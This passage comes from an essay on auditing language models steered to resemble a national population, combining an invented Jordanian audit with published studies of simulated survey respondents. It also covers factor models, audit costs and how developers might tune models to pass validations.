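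The developer and a group of critics agree on the pass marks and freeze the model. Across 20 wordings, including reversed answer options and opposite items, the model's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, well within the agreed limit. The auditors then register predictions for 40 new questions in the next national survey, and compare the model's advice on 60 everyday problems with that of 500 Jordanians.

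| Test | Unsteered | Steered to Egypt | Simple baseline | Steered to Jordan | Human ceiling | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre alignment, new questions | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.03 above every alternative | Pass |
| Structure, 30 groups | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.33 | Fail |
| Advice on everyday problems | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.03 above every alternative | Fail |
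| Members prefer it to the Egyptian version | – | – | 50% | 64% | 73% | 60% | Pass |

The simple baseline for the centre is the average of the other countries in the survey. For structure, it is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. For advice, it is an even split between the two courses of action in each problem, and for the members' choices it is chance. The ceiling for the members' choices is how often they preferred a text by a Jordanian to one by the Egyptian version.

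Steering raised the centre score from 0.80 to 0.90, which is the figure a developer would normally announce. Steering the model to Egypt would have produced 0.06 of that gain. The remaining 0.04 is a third of the possible improvement over the Egyptian version ($g = 0.33$). This 0.04 gain is real, because the questions were new and nobody knew the answers when the auditors registered the predictions.

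The model's structure score is no better than random labels produce. Its average accuracy for the 30 groups is 0.86, whereas giving every group the Jordanian average would have scored 0.93. The advice also hardly changed. It was 0.01 closer to Jordanians' advice than the Egyptian version's was, which is about 5 per cent of the possible improvement.

The members' approval does not make up for these failures. They read short explanations of single survey answers and chose the one that sounded more like someone from their own community. A model that attributes the same typical answer to every Jordanian can do well on this test, because no member sees enough answers to notice that they don't vary from person to person.

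Only the first claim holds, and in a narrower form. Across the wordings tested, the model estimates how Jordanian adults as a whole divide on new questions of this kind better than the alternatives do, with a typical error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ministry could use it to choose which draft questions are worth putting to a national sample, but not to predict which region will oppose a policy, and it could not present the model's advice as what Jordanians would say. The critics were right about structure and behaviour, but they would have to accept that neither memory nor fitting to the old questions explains the better national estimate.

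### A real combined audit

No published study covers all six steps for a model steered to a country, but *Plausible but Not Valid* combines several of them. In it, Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement with work and attitudes to change. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each listing eleven details such as age, education and managerial role, and had each model fill in the questionnaire as each person.

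They scored every model on five components and combined them into one number:

$$\text{PSS} = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G$$

$D$ measures how close the model's shares of answers are to the human ones, and $C$ measures whether the same pairs of questions correlate. $R$ compares how consistent the answers within one scale are for the model and for humans. In the human data, people with better attitudes to change are more engaged and therefore perform better, and $M$ measures whether this chain of influence is equally strong in the model's answers. $G$ measures whether groups such as managers and other staff differ in the right direction and by the right amount.

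The audit includes human references and a statistical baseline called a Gaussian copula, which reproduces the share of each answer and the correlations between answers without processing any language. The version in the table was fitted only to data from the 163 employees whose profiles the models did not receive.

| Source of answers | D | C | R | M | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.886 |
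| Copula from the other 163 people | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.824 |
| MiniMax M3, the best model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.814 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.809 |
| Average answer of the 37 models | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.560 |

The best language model only matched the statistical baseline. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, which was trained on 163 completed questionnaires while the models were given only profiles, but it is the relevant comparison for anyone who already has a small real sample. Averaging all the models' answers, which could have cancelled some of their errors, did worse than any single model.

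Further tests found problems that the total doesn't show. A simple classifier could tell each model's respondents from real people almost perfectly. Of seven chains of influence that had no detectable effect in the human data, four showed an effect in the models' pooled answers.

The audit also checked whether the models' answers depended on the details that should matter, and they largely did. The researchers changed one detail in every profile and measured the shift in human standard deviations. Switching between manager and non-manager shifted the answers by 0.49, close to the real difference of 0.46. Switching gender shifted them by only 0.06, and the human data showed no significant gender difference.

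Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider the models good enough to suggest the direction of an effect in a pilot study. They recommend a statistical baseline for planning how large a study should be, and they find no support for replacing human respondents. Their evidence comes from one online sample of employees, 76 per cent of them women. The audit did not test open-ended behaviour or ask members of the population to judge the answers.

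The total score is less informative than it looks. MiniMax M3 leads because of its near-perfect $M$, on which the real answers of the same 100 people score only 0.71. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up with 47 language models, also scored a second sample of 100 real employees against the first. The second sample averaged 0.79, while eight models scored higher, the best at 0.84. With 100 people, some components are too noisy to separate a good model from a real sample, so these scores don't show that the eight models resemble Lithuanian employees more than other Lithuanian employees do. The shares of answers still separated them clearly, at 0.99 for the second sample and at most 0.90 for any model, which is a good reason to report each component separately.

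The follow-up also corrects a mistake in the first published version, which had not reversed the models' answers to reverse-worded questions before comparing them with human answers. The correction changed the models' ranking but not the main conclusion. The researchers now recommend checking one item with an obvious answer, such as "I usually resist new ideas", before trusting any comparison.

### What formal models add

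Psychologists use latent factor models to decide whether several tests measure the same thing. These models assume that an unobserved trait, such as mathematical ability, partly determines a person's scores on many tests, and they estimate the trait from the correlations between those scores. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when researchers apply this method to language models, the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better on almost everything. Methods from computer science account for size, but they ignore measurement error and fit the observed benchmarks too closely.

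Kearns combined the two approaches. In the combined model, a language model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, allowing for error. The combined model predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than the computer-science method did.

Value-steering could use the same idea. Let $y_{mt}$ be the score of steered model $m$ on test $t$:

$$y_{mt} = a_t + \lambda_t\,\theta_m + \gamma_t\,s_m + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

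Here $\theta_m$ is how closely the model resembles Jordanians, $s_m$ is its general skill at following instructions, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is error. The test's difficulty is $a_t$, and its sensitivities to $\theta_m$ and $s_m$ are $\lambda_t$ and $\gamma_t$. Suppose that, across many steered models, survey scores correlate at 0.6 both with scores for Jordanian-style advice and with scores on an arithmetic test. General skill may explain both correlations, so the first is not enough to show that the two Jordanian tests measure $\theta$. Their correlation would be evidence for $\theta$ if it remained after accounting for skill and helped to predict scores on a third Jordanian test.

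This approach needs scores from many models steered to the same country, and few studies have more than a handful. It also cannot identify what the shared factor is. If every test rewards the same stereotype of Jordanians, $\theta$ will measure the stereotype, so the approach still depends on good human data and on the judgments of members of the population.

### Cost and responsibility

Running the models costs far less than paying for national samples, people to answer the everyday problems and members to judge the texts. The main comparison in *Plausible but Not Valid* cost roughly $90 to $160 for 37 models, and the follow-up cost $15.05 for eleven newer ones. An auditor can save money by starting with the coherence and reliability checks, which need few people or none, and stopping if the model fails. An auditor can also join an existing survey, as Bafna and colleagues did in Baltimore.

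*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* divides the work between three parties: the provider supplies evidence of what the model can do, the organisation that wants to use it justifies using it locally, and a designated assessor checks whether the evidence supports the claim. In the invented case, the ministry could not rely on the developer's general results. A survey institute that doesn't sell simulated surveys would make a suitable assessor, since it can keep new questions secret and reach a proper sample. Jordanians should help to set the pass marks, because errors would harm them.

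An audit also applies only to the version tested. In the follow-up by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the newest release scored below its predecessor in eight of ten product lines, and in five of those the drop was larger than the noise. No line improved by more than the noise. The noisy $M$ component accounts for much of some drops, but without it the newest release still scored lower in nine lines. A developer who updates a steered model should therefore repeat at least the less demanding steps, which is difficult if a company changes a model without changing its name.

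### Tuning to the validation itself

If these tests became standard, developers would train and select models to pass them. Johnson argues that benchmarks measure models but also shape what they appear to be, and the same would be true of a six-step validation.

Training a model to pass the validation can be harmless. If a developer trains a model on regional differences in 200 old questions and it then predicts the regional differences in 40 new ones, the training has worked, and it doesn't matter that the developer aimed for that result. But if the developer can train on the test's own questions, everyday problems or judges, a good result shows only that the model fits those, which is still surface agreement, though across more material.

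Repeated attempts raise the chance that a model that should fail will pass, even when the questions are secret. Suppose an audit wrongly passes 5 per cent of the models that should fail. If a developer submits ten such models and the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Auditors should therefore draw new questions for each attempt, limit the number of attempts and publish how many each developer has made.

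A developer can also improve a score without changing the model. *Probable but Not Valid* tested a new type of model that returns a probability for each point on a scale instead of writing an answer. One such model, Jev 1.13, had a total score of 0.681 when the researchers rounded its average answer and 0.786 when they took its most probable answer. Drawing answers at random from the same probabilities brought the share of each answer closer to the population's but weakened the correlations between questions. Because the method affects which properties of the population are lost, the developer has to specify it in the registered plan, before seeing the results.

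Members' judgments need particular care because people's own values can differ from what they believe their community values, as Re3Culture showed. A model trained to win members' approval could learn to appeal to this shared image of the community, so its scores on the sixth step would rise while its match with people's actual views got worse. One safeguard is to keep members' judgments out of training. Another is to choose the type of open-ended task at random after the developer has frozen the model, so that one audit might use advice to a relative and the next a letter to a newspaper.

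No finite set of tests can prove that a model would resemble Jordanians in every situation. But an independent auditor can draw questions, tasks and respondents at random from the range the model is claimed to cover. If the model kept passing, critics who still called the match superficial would have to name a kind of question or situation within that range where they expect it to fail, and the auditor could include it in the next round of tests.
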